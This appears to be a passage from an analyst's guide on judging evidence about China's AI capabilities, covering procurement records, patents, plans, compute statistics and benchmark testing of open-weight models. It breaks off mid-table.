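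Official usage fits that finding. Heide quotes a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which doesn't mention humans. In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of 24 senior leaders, called for attention to 通用人工智能. Within weeks Beijing's city government published measures under that name, much of which dealt with finding chips and data for companies that build large models.

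"General-purpose AI" is therefore the safer default, though it can mislead too. The Beijing measures also backed research on alternative routes to general AI. CSET's translators used "general purpose" in the title of Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article about Song-Chun Zhu. Zhu is a scientist who wants to model human cognition, and he may well mean something close to AGI. One test is to write the conclusion with one translation and then swap in the other. If the conclusion changes, it rests on the translator's choice and needs other evidence, such as a budget or a named project.

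### What each kind of document can support

Technical papers are good evidence that a named group tried a method. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for Recorded Future, describes a June 2024 paper in which researchers, some from China's Academy of Military Science, adapted Meta's Llama 13B for open-source intelligence. They claimed that their model could support commanders' decisions. The experiment doesn't show that any commander used it, and the researchers warned that existing language models make up too much to be used directly in such work.

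An inventor can patent a design without selling or fielding a product. In October 2024 a research academy of the state arms maker Norinco applied to patent a military language model that would learn from five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and agents' reports. (Haver's summary dates the filing to December, but the note that links to the patent gives 24 October, so the record is worth checking.) The patent office's approval in May 2025 doesn't mean that soldiers have the system. References to foreign models also need careful reading. An application from the National University of Defense Technology has OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver couldn't tell whether the inventors had used any OpenAI product.

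Stock-exchange filings are more reliable about a company's finances than about its technology. TRS, a Chinese software company, reported 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) of revenue from its open-source intelligence business in 2024, and 90 new defence customers. Even if those customers had supplied all the revenue, they would have paid only about $38,000 each, which suggests trials or subscriptions more than large systems. The company's claim that a DeepSeek model made its product much more effective is closer to advertising. A prospectus, which a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, usually contains more information, because it covers several years of accounts and describes the risks to the business. The model developers Z.ai and MiniMax have both listed, so analysts can read a prospectus for each.

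Job advertisements are most useful for small facts that nobody had a reason to hide. Haver cites a recruitment notice to show that the academy with the patent belongs to Norinco. An advertisement for engineers who know Huawei's chips would suggest that a lab uses them or plans to, but it wouldn't show how many the lab has.

Policy documents show which subjects leaders want officials to work on. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The count is good evidence of political attention but not of results. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, complained in the same forum that the plan has many aspirations and few specifics.

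Chinese experts are franker about weaknesses when they write for each other. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the army wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. They worried about poor data, weak sensors, inadequate testing and AI that commanders couldn't trust, and many thought that China was behind the United States. Since they were addressing colleagues, they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But Bresnick cautions that they may not know about the most secret work, and that open criticism of the army can damage a career. Bresnick therefore treats a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that China needs to improve in it. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, because researchers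 who want funding also recommend their own field.

Interviews can reveal things nobody writes down, but each depends on one person's knowledge and interests. In Yuan's article, Zhu argues that China shouldn't simply follow the American emphasis on data and computing power. Zhu heads an institute that pursues a different method, so the article is good evidence of a debate among Chinese scientists but not of national strategy.

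On a lab visit, the hosts choose the rooms and the speakers. A visitor should note each speaker's job, the exact question, and whether a manager or an interpreter was present. The visitor should then ask for something a second person can confirm, such as how many days a team waited to start its last training run. A general statement like "We are short of chips" is only a lead. An analyst using a leaked transcript, such as the one from DeepSeek, must also establish that it is genuine.

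### Nine thousand requests from the Chinese army

Procurement notices are usually the most direct evidence outsiders have of the Chinese army's use of AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the army published between January 2023 and December 2024. Some are open tenders, some are requests for price quotations, and some are statements that a unit intends to buy.

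The researchers selected the requests from a larger set of procurement documents, using Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "target recognition" and having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assess whether each document concerned AI. The same model translated the requests and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked a subset of its output. They then read many of the requests themselves and consulted the Chinese text of those on the study's subjects: command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

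The researchers excluded medical systems but included anything else that might involve developing or using AI, including data collection and hardware that could support it. Many requests on space and cyber operations did not make clear whether the buyer wanted AI, and the researchers tended to include them. One purchase can also generate several notices. The total therefore does not mean that the army sought 9,000 AI systems. The researchers did not count requests by technique or task, because many were vague or covered several at once, so the study shows what the army asked for but not in what proportions.

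Army buyers wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, to find submarines in sonar data and to track satellites. They also requested portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Some wanted chips designed by Nvidia or AMD, or models from DeepSeek. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They think the army was so specific in public to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. They found no requests for major weapons, and the data exclude classified purchases.

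A request shows that an office wanted something and was willing to ask for it openly. Before soldiers can rely on what was requested, a supplier has to win the contract and deliver a product that passes its tests, and a unit has to keep using it. One buyer, for example, asked for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. The 97% is a requirement rather than a measured result. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the requests led to working systems or how well any systems performed. Likewise, the requests show that army buyers prefer American chips, which matters for export controls, but not that they got them.

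*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers the stage after requests, using 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in the same two years. The researchers again used keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. An award notice gives the winner and usually a price, but it doesn't prove delivery. The researchers did not match awards to requests, so dividing 2,857 by 9,000 wouldn't give the share of requests that ended in a contract.

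Which kind of supplier leads in the study depends on how one counts. State-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties were 11 of the top 15 winners. But among the 338 organisations that won at least twice, companies with no declared state ownership received 764 contracts, more than state firms or research institutions did. The study also reports that awards rose by 16% between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20%. The rise could mean that the army bought more or that it published more of its purchases.

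Outsiders can't easily check the work because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual requests, given how sensitive the requests are. They do invite readers to ask about sources.

### What Recorded Future means by "likely"

Haver studied a narrower subject, the Chinese army's use of generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) for intelligence work. Chinese buyers often write only "large model", and Haver didn't count such a model as generative unless other information confirmed it. Hundreds of procurement records probably referred to generative AI, but only three looked like attempts to acquire it for intelligence. Another 15 were plausible but unconfirmed. Many of the records Haver set aside would probably have counted under CSET's looser definition.

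The three cases offer little detail. In April 2025 an unnamed army or defence-industry buyer announced that it wanted a large model to analyse internet data. In August 2024 a shipbuilding institute asked for document-processing tools that would probably use OpenAI's technology. The third case was a tender for a system to detect disease outbreaks from online data. It is the only one for which Haver reports a leading bidder, the company Zhongke Wenge.

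Haver expresses confidence in each judgement using the terms of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US agencies' standard for analysis, in which "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Haver judges that the army and the defence industry have "likely" procured generative AI for intelligence, and that the army "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. The second judgement rests on more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records, though one document can contain several of them. Haver also thinks it "likely" that the army uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence, but the evidence is a claim by TRS, which sells such a product.

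The percentages allow a simple calculation. If each of the three cases has a 55% chance of being genuine, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is genuine is

1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91.

If each of the three cases has a 55% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine comes to 91%, and the chance that all three are is 0.55³, or about 17%. At 80% each, those figures are 99% and 51%. Haver can therefore be surer of the general finding than of any single example. But one analyst judged three similar documents by the same method, so if one judgment is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, and the 91% is too high.

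Haver's grades give a degree of confidence for each claim, which CSET's study does not. They measure confidence that the army bought or used something, not whether it works, and Haver does not assess the technical claims of the army or its suppliers. The patent evidence is easier to check than the procurement evidence because anyone can look up the six main applications, five from army institutes and one from the Norinco academy, whereas Recorded Future does not share the procurement records. The two types of evidence come from different authors with different purposes, and together they are strong evidence that parts of the army want generative AI for intelligence.

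### Counting papers, citations and patents

A single document proves little, and a ranking of countries based on thousands of documents depends on how they are counted. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives China 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and 22.6% of the citations, more than any other country. The United States came first when the index counted only the 100 most-cited publications of each year from 2021 to 2023. Both results are correct, because the first describes the volume of research and the second describes where a few very influential papers came from.

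Paper counts and citation counts are weak evidence of which country has the best models. Citations take years to build up, and unpublished work by American labs isn't counted. Researchers also have to decide how to count papers with authors in several countries. If three authors work in Beijing and one in Boston, the paper can count as one for each country, or as 0.75 for China and 0.25 for the United States.

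Patent counts are even easier to misread. China received 69.7% of the world's AI patents in 2023, according to the same index, but South Korea and Luxembourg stand out per capita. Chinese local governments also subsidised patents for years, which gave companies and universities a reason to file for inventions of little value. Anyone who cites a patent count should state whether it covers applications or grants, which patent offices it includes and how its compilers identified AI patents.

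### Many articles, one source

Analysts also miscount evidence when they treat each news article as a separate source. In September 2025 the study by McFaul and colleagues spread quickly. CSET publicised a Wall Street Journal article about it, and CSET's *New players in China’s AI sector spur concern over ‘military-civilian fusion’* (2025) lists coverage in Inside AI Policy and Defense One. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* and Daily Security Review's *China Is Blurring the Lines Between Civilian AI and Military Power* also retold the findings. These five reports agree because they all describe the same 2,857 notices, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting.

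Secondhand accounts can also leave out researchers' doubts. McFaul and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Beijing's policy of joining civilian and military industry had caused the trends they found. Daily Security Review, retelling their findings, called the process "not speculative" and part of a deliberate Chinese strategy.

When several articles repeat an unusual number such as 2,857, searching for it leads back to the study they all drew on. Without such a number, the analyst has to follow each article's links to the earliest source or compare the wording. For instance, Probasco and colleagues quote a request for software to detect "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease, and so does Haver. They almost certainly used the same tender, so it counts as one source. CSET's two procurement studies also share two authors and a classification method, and an error in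 that method would affect both. For the disease-warning system, a separate source would be the supplier's accounts, or a paper by army doctors on how many outbreaks it had detected.

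## Plans, targets and announcements as evidence

An army tender names something that an office wants within months. Ministers' speeches and national plans describe projects that may take a decade, and some will never happen. These speeches and plans are still useful evidence if the analyst works out how far each project has progressed since its announcement.

### From statement to result

Projects go through six stages, and some stall at each one. Somebody announces the project, investors or a treasury fund it, contractors build it, staff operate it, customers use it, and finally it produces a result that outsiders can examine.

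| Rung | Evidence that would confirm it | Why many projects go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The original document, with its issuer, date and a measurable goal | The announcement served its purpose, or its sponsor moved to another post |
| Funded | A budget line, a signed loan, capital that investors have paid in | The builder can't get chips, land or a power permit |
| Built | Satellite images, a completion notice, delivery records for the hardware | Nobody on site can make thousands of chips work together |
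| Operating | Power use, maintenance contracts, a working service | Customers are far away, or want a different kind of chip |
| Used | Hours sold, rental income, named customers | The work is trivial, or users leave when subsidies end |
| Producing results | A model, product or discovery that others can test and trace to the project | The result is poor, or would have come without the project |

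An analyst should record the most advanced stage of a project that someone other than its promoter has confirmed, along with the date. If a mayor claims that a data centre is in full operation, that confirms only that the centre has been "announced". A satellite image of finished cooling plant is enough to classify it as "built", and a customer's accounts might show that it is "used". Some projects first come to notice at a later stage. Most foreigners first heard of DeepSeek when it released a model, with no official announcement beforehand.

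### What officials want from a plan

Chinese officials write plans mainly for other Chinese officials, but foreign readers often treat them as schedules. One example is the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with five other agencies. It sets targets for the country's total computing power of 220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025, and targets of 30, 40 and 50 AI computing centres for the same years. (One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second.)

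Local officials can see from those numbers what their superiors will look for. The ministry asks local governments to write their own implementation plans, and a mayor who wants promotion has an obvious reason to open a computing centre. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that a related scheme to move computing to western China, where power is cheap, made local governments compete with each other and led to speculative overbuilding.

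Plans also help people ask for money and other resources. The 2023 plan urges investment funds, banks and private investors to support computing projects, but doesn't name a sum. Companies and provinces then use the plan's vocabulary when they apply for loans, land or electricity, because it can greatly improve their chances. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, the national planning agency stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight designated hubs. Such a rule gives developers a strong incentive to describe almost any project as part of a hub and built on Chinese chips.

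Other passages are slogans. The 2023 plan has headings such as "Compute + Finance" and "Compute + Healthcare", each followed by things that "we must" encourage or accelerate. To tell slogans from commitments, an analyst can look for a number, a deadline, a responsible office and a source of money. The 2023 targets for computing power have a number and a deadline, while most of the "Compute +" passages have none of the four.

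### The 2017 plan and its foreign readers

The State Council's 2017 AI plan set goals for three dates. By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced in the world, and the core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion). By 2025, China was to make major theoretical breakthroughs and lead the world in some technologies and applications, with a core industry above 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to lead the world in theory, technology and applications, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan.

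ChinaLpassed its second target for the size of its core AI industry early. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, put the industry at 578 billion yuan in 2023. But "core AI industry" has no fixed boundary, so whoever chooses which companies to count also influences whether China has met the target.

The technical goals are harder to score. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition, but when OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 that May, no Chinese lab had anything comparable. In 2025 Chinese labs led in open-weight models, but their best models were still months behind American ones. Whether that counts as leading in "some technologies" depends on which technologies the reader chooses.

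China's 2017 AI development plan was a poor guide to where progress would come from. It emphasized swarm intelligence and systems that combine people and machines, and that November the science ministry picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a "national team". Alibaba did become one of the strongest model developers, but so did DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were not founded until 2023.

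Within months, foreigners were treating the plan's goals as a forecast. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030, the same three dates as in the plan. He was wrong about the first two, at least for the most capable models. People who dismissed the plan as propaganda weren't much more accurate, because officials did act on it. By 2019, the education ministry had approved AI degrees at 35 universities. Nobody has managed to determine how much of China's later success came from such measures and how much came from companies that would have built models anyway.

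### Money announced and money spent

In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan fund for AI, about $16 billion. That year an American air force general estimated that China's spending on AI would reach $70 billion by 2020. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET checked such claims against budgets and grant records. They provisionally estimated that China's total public spending on AI research and development in 2018, including military spending, was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, at most about half of what Tianjin alone had announced.

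The two sums measure different things, since Tianjin's was a target for a fund that would invest in companies over many years, whereas Acharya and Arnold were estimating one year of research spending. Much of the confusion comes from "guidance funds", which governments set up to attract other investors' money. A later CSET study by Ngor Luong, Arnold and Ben Murphy reported that Chinese guidance funds in all industries had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan by early 2020 but had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43%. The money they raised had not necessarily reached a company. Both studies predate the boom in AI data centres, so neither gives a current level of spending, but people still report fund targets as if they were expenditures.

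### Clusters that exist on paper

Some projects get money and hardware and still fall short of what their owners claim. To train a large model, a lab needs a cluster, which is a set of chips connected so that they can work together on one task. An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, divided China's "10,000-card clusters" into three kinds, according to ChinaTalk's account of two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024. In a fake cluster, a company owns 10,000 AI chips but has scattered them across several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. In a pseudo-cluster, the chips are in one building, but separate groups of them train separate models. A true cluster can use all 10,000 chips to train one model, which requires very fast networking, good scheduling software and ways to keep going when hardware fails.

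An had a commercial interest in making this point, because Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and would like other companies to stop buying their own. The distinction is still sound, because a company can serve many small customers from a fake cluster but cannot use it to train a frontier model. Official statistics for the end of 2025 include 42 clusters of 10,000 cards, but the news reports of that figure don't explain how officials distinguished true clusters from fake ones.

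Many of the chips were little used. TMTPost, a Chinese outlet, estimated that AI computing centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 (a card-hour is one chip available for one hour) and that customers used 560 million of them, about a third. If the chips were available around the clock, 1.7 billion card-hours corresponds to only about 390,000 chips, so the estimate may leave out much of the country's stock. A higher figure, that up to 80% of new capacity sat idle, comes from unnamed Chinese publications, which MIT Technology Review cited and TechRadar then repeated. Falling rents give some independent support for low use. TechSpot reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, though H100 rents were falling in other countries too.

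The magazines' explanation is that companies and local governments rushed to buy chips in 2023, assuming that owning them would bring in money. Many buyers had never run a computing centre, and some built where electricity was cheap but customers were few. Most of the companies that had planned to train their own large models then gave up, and demand from users of finished models had not yet grown enough to make up the difference.

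Officials responded by requiring contractors to do more than build a hall and collect payment. The city of Dezhou, in a tender worth about 200 million yuan, required the contractor to operate the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it each year, which meant finding users. In Zhengzhou, local firms received free computing vouchers, which Sixth Tone presents as a sign that idle centres could still give start-ups cheap computing.

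The figures on idle chips are now old. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reported that models in China processed about 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day. By the end of June 2026 the daily total had passed 500 trillion, according to the head of the National Data Administration (NDA), quoted in *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势* (Wang, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, daily use had grown almost ninefold from the 2025 average, and many of the idle chips are presumably now in use. Local governments' centres may have benefited least from this growth. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) still singled them out when describing how unevenly customers used AI computing centres.

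A local announcement of 1 billion yuan for computing gives a rough idea of how much these losses matter. If the sponsor raises 43% of the money, as guidance funds did, and customers use 33% of the computing it buys, as in early 2024, then only about 140 million yuan's worth is used. The two rates come from different years and different kinds of project, so an analyst should replace them with local ones wherever possible.

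### How many chips is 1,590,000 petaFLOPS?

A figure from 2026 illustrates another problem with official totals. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* wrote that a speech on the NDA's website put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second.

To convert this into H100-equivalents, the analyst has to know what kind of operation the officials counted. Chips can store each number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Fewer bits give less precision and much greater speed, and AI mostly runs on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The same total therefore stands for very different quantities of hardware:

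| If officials counted | Peak speed of one H100, operations per second | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 trillion | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit operations | 989 trillion | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit operations | 67 trillion | 24 million |

The highest answer is 30 times the lowest. Liu's newspaper report of April 2026 gives the total without a format, and so does Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The missing detail is in Xinhua's Chinese article of 9 June 2026 on the NDA's annual report, which confirms the total and adds "FP16" in brackets. FP16 means 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the middle row applies:

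1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.989 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

The unit's definition uses 8-bit speed, but most of the chips in question run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does, so the choice between them hardly changes the result.

Even without the Xinhua article, an analyst could have ruled out the bottom row, because 24 million H100e exceeds the 20 million that ChinaTalk quotes from Epoch AI for the leading chip designers' combined output. The middle row is also close to ChinaTalk's own count of about 1.8 million inside China. But it may still be too high, because chipmakers often advertise twice a chip's ordinary speed, which the chip reaches only when half of certain numbers are zeros. If officials added up these advertised speeds, the real figure would be nearer 0.8 million.

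Journalists had already misinterpreted a similar number. On 21 April 2026 a vice-minister at MIIT said that AI computing capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The South China Morning Post compared this with the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and got a ratio of more than 6,000. Its story, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), described a possible "dark pool" of hidden capacity.

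The Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit speed. According to the story, the two figures are not directly comparable, and 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the Top500's stricter standard, though it never names either format. This correction reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700. The remaining gap doesn't measure hidden capacity, because the Top500 lists only machines whose owners submit results, and few commercial AI data centres in any country have ever appeared on it. At 16 bits, the minister's figure comes to about 1.9 million H100e, which is unremarkable compared with the total for December.

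Comparing figures from different years is just as risky. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS for all computing in China in 2024, in 32-bit operations. For the same year, Gu reports an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 725 EFLOPS for AI computing alone. AI computing is only part of the total, so the two figures must use different formats. Anyone who compared 280 with the following year's 1,590 would conclude that capacity had grown more than fivefold.

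Even when the format stays the same, officials may change what they count. China Daily (2025) reported that the NDA's head announced a total of 780,000 petaFLOPS in August 2025. The figure for the end of that year is twice as high. At 16 bits, the increase equals about 820,000 H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever produced. Builders probably didn't install that much in a few months, and wider coverage is a likelier explanation for at least part of the jump.

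The total also describes capacity on the "built" rung. The national platform meant to share computing between regions could schedule only 110,000 petaFLOPS, according to Global Times. That was about 7% of the total, which is one measure of how far the plan for a single national computing network had got. The other 93% isn't necessarily idle, since Alibaba, for example, can use its own chips without a government platform.

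### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

Final numbers are now available for two older episodes. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly boasted about missiles. In November 1959 he told Soviet journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in one year. American intelligence agencies had little evidence to check this against, because spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In a national estimate of August 1958, they judged that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap".

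American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers. Historians now think about four were operational, and that the United States had been ahead all along. Khrushchev's boast only partly caused the overestimate. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce, but politicians repeated it as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would have.

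In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. Its planners wanted a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. They also hoped for translation software with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. None of this was meant to deceive anyone. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. The US Defense Department started its own programme and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade.

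The Japanese government spent about $400 million on the project. By 1992 its researchers had built a respectable machine with 512 processors and a speed near the bottom of the target range. Hardly anyone wanted it, because cheap general-purpose computers had improved so much in the meantime. The project never delivered the translator, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project had reached the "operating" stage on schedule but went no further. A foreign analyst who tracked only money and hardware would have judged it a success until the end.

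### Was China racing to AGI in 2024?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among its recommendations. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China is racing to build AGI and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The report does document Chinese state support for AI and the army's interest in it. This shows that China has a broad, funded AI policy, but showing that it is racing to build AGI would take separate evidence.

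Some evidence existed outside the report. Hannas and Chang had spent years documenting Chinese research on general AI, the Politburo had used the term in 2023, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said publicly that the company's goal was AGI. But the translation of the official phrases is disputed, and Liang was speaking for a private lab. Some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI in 2024, so "China is racing" was true in that sense. The commission's proposal made sense as a response only if the Chinese state had a programme with that aim, and nobody had identified a budget, a deadline or a responsible office for one.

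The scattering of chips is also evidence against such a programme. A government rushing to train one enormous model would put its best chips in a few places, but China's local governments were putting chips in data centres that nobody had learned to run. The state's later targets are mostly about everyday use. Its "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues more generally that the idea of a race oversimplifies what each country wants.

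None of this rules out a secret programme, and the evidence has changed somewhat since. Wang reports that a state research institute announced in November 2026 that single Chinese clusters were passing 100,000 cards. A cluster that large would suit an attempt at AGI, but it would also suit training an ordinary commercial model.

### Qian's three errors

Qian attributes the belief that China is winning to three mistakes: treating ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as representative of the whole. Schmidt's forecast is a clear case of the first mistake.

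Qian's discussion of data illustrates the second. Chinese and American labs begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and large platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data. More of the progress now comes from later stages of training, which need specialised data that raw records of people's lives can't easily supply. Both points weaken the argument that a surveillance state with a billion internet users must have an advantage in training AI.

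Third, Qian looks at talent. Several well-known researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it doesn't cover researchers who never left China, whom DeepSeek is known for hiring.

Qian wants to show that fear of China is a bad reason not to regulate American AI, and looks only for errors that overstate China's capability. People who think China is weak make errors too. An empty data centre in one province, for example, doesn't show that Chinese computing as a whole is idle. A missed target can also mislead, since a country may fall short of an extravagant goal and still have advanced faster than any other.

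### When the plan was right

Chinese plans sometimes predict results very well, so dismissing them as slogans can be a mistake. In 2020 the State Council set a target for "new energy vehicles", mostly battery cars and plug-in hybrids, to make up about 20% of new vehicle sales by 2025. Their share reached 25.6% in 2022 and 40.9% in 2024.

This plan differed from the 2017 AI plan in several ways. Its target was a share of sales, which outsiders could check against registrations and, later, against shipments of the cars to foreign ports. The government backed it with substantial financial support, which Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Regulators penalised carmakers that sold too few electric models, and dozens of companies competed for buyers, so failure in one city didn't stop the others. In 2016 the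 finance ministry named five bus makers that had improperly obtained about 1 billion yuan in subsidies, but the market was large enough that this fraud didn't matter much.

A well-funded plan with a clear numerical target can still fail. China's industrial policy *Made in China 2025* called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and analysts commonly applied those goals to computer chips. The research firm IC Insights calculated that chips made in China met only about 16% of Chinese demand in 2020. Chinese chipmakers needed foreign machines that they couldn't replace, and foreign governments could block the sale of those machines. Electric cars had no comparable bottleneck, since Chinese companies already made the batteries.

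China's 2023 computing plan set a target of 260 EFLOPS for 2024, and the National Data Administration (NDA) reported 280. However, the plan doesn't specify a number format, and the reported figure is the government's own. Officials can meet a target for installed hardware simply by buying more of it, and some have ended up with idle data centres as a result.

By these standards, the forecast of 10,000 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, which Wang reports, deserves more weight than the 2017 plan's goal of leading the world in the same year. Reaching it from the 2,592 EFLOPS announced for September 2026 would require growth of about 37% a year, compared with 146% in the twelve months before that date. Chips are the weak point, as they were for *Made in China 2025*. An analyst could reasonably expect China to come close to 10,000 EFLOPS, but how many of those chips will be in true clusters and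 what anyone will train on them are separate questions.

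## Testing a released model

When a lab publishes a model's weights, an analyst can run the model to find out what the lab has managed to train, which a country's total computing power in EFLOPS doesn't show. This is the strongest public evidence of AI capability. The analyst sets the tasks and marks the answers, so the result doesn't depend on the developer's word. Anyone else can download the same weights and repeat the test, even years later.

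Tests of open-weight models can still go wrong, often because the tester has set the model up badly. A score applies only to the version tested and the instructions, tools and limits used, and a careless choice of any of these can make a strong model look mediocre.

### Running the test

CAISI has published enough about its evaluations for others to copy the main steps.

1. Fix the tests in advance. The evaluator writes down the benchmarks, scoring rules and comparison models before seeing any results, so that nobody can drop a test because of who did badly on it.
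2. Serve the model with its developer's settings. These include how long an answer may be, how much randomness goes into it and how long the model may reason first. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers also used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics problems, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower.
3. Reproduce at least one score that the developer has published. A much lower result suggests a faulty installation. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It checked GLM-5.2 on the same questions and on a mathematics competition.
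4. Add held-out tests, whose questions are not public. A developer may have trained its model on public questions, either on purpose or because they were on web pages in the training data.
5. Give every model the same budget and tools.
6. Report the uncertainty, including the uncertainty in the differences between models.

Equal budgets take some arithmetic. For long tasks, CAISI runs each model as an agent, which means that a program carries out the model's chosen action, returns the result and asks for the next action. The run ends after a fixed number of "weighted tokens". An output token counts in full, each unique input token counts as 0.23, and each token of total input adds 0.02. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens and reads 200,000 different ones, but rereads them so often that its total input reaches 1 million. It has used

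50,000 + 0.23 × 200,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 116,000 weighted tokens,

or about 12% of the 1 million that CAISI allows for its longer tasks.

The gap between two models can depend on whether they have tools. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Without tools, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 36.8. When both could search and run code, Opus 5 scored 63.6 and V4.1 Flash scored 63.9. An analyst who quotes only one of these pairs can mislead readers about the size of the gap.

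### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks across five domains, and two of the benchmarks are held out. The table gives the percentage scores of V4 Pro and two American models.

| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
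| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Held out | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
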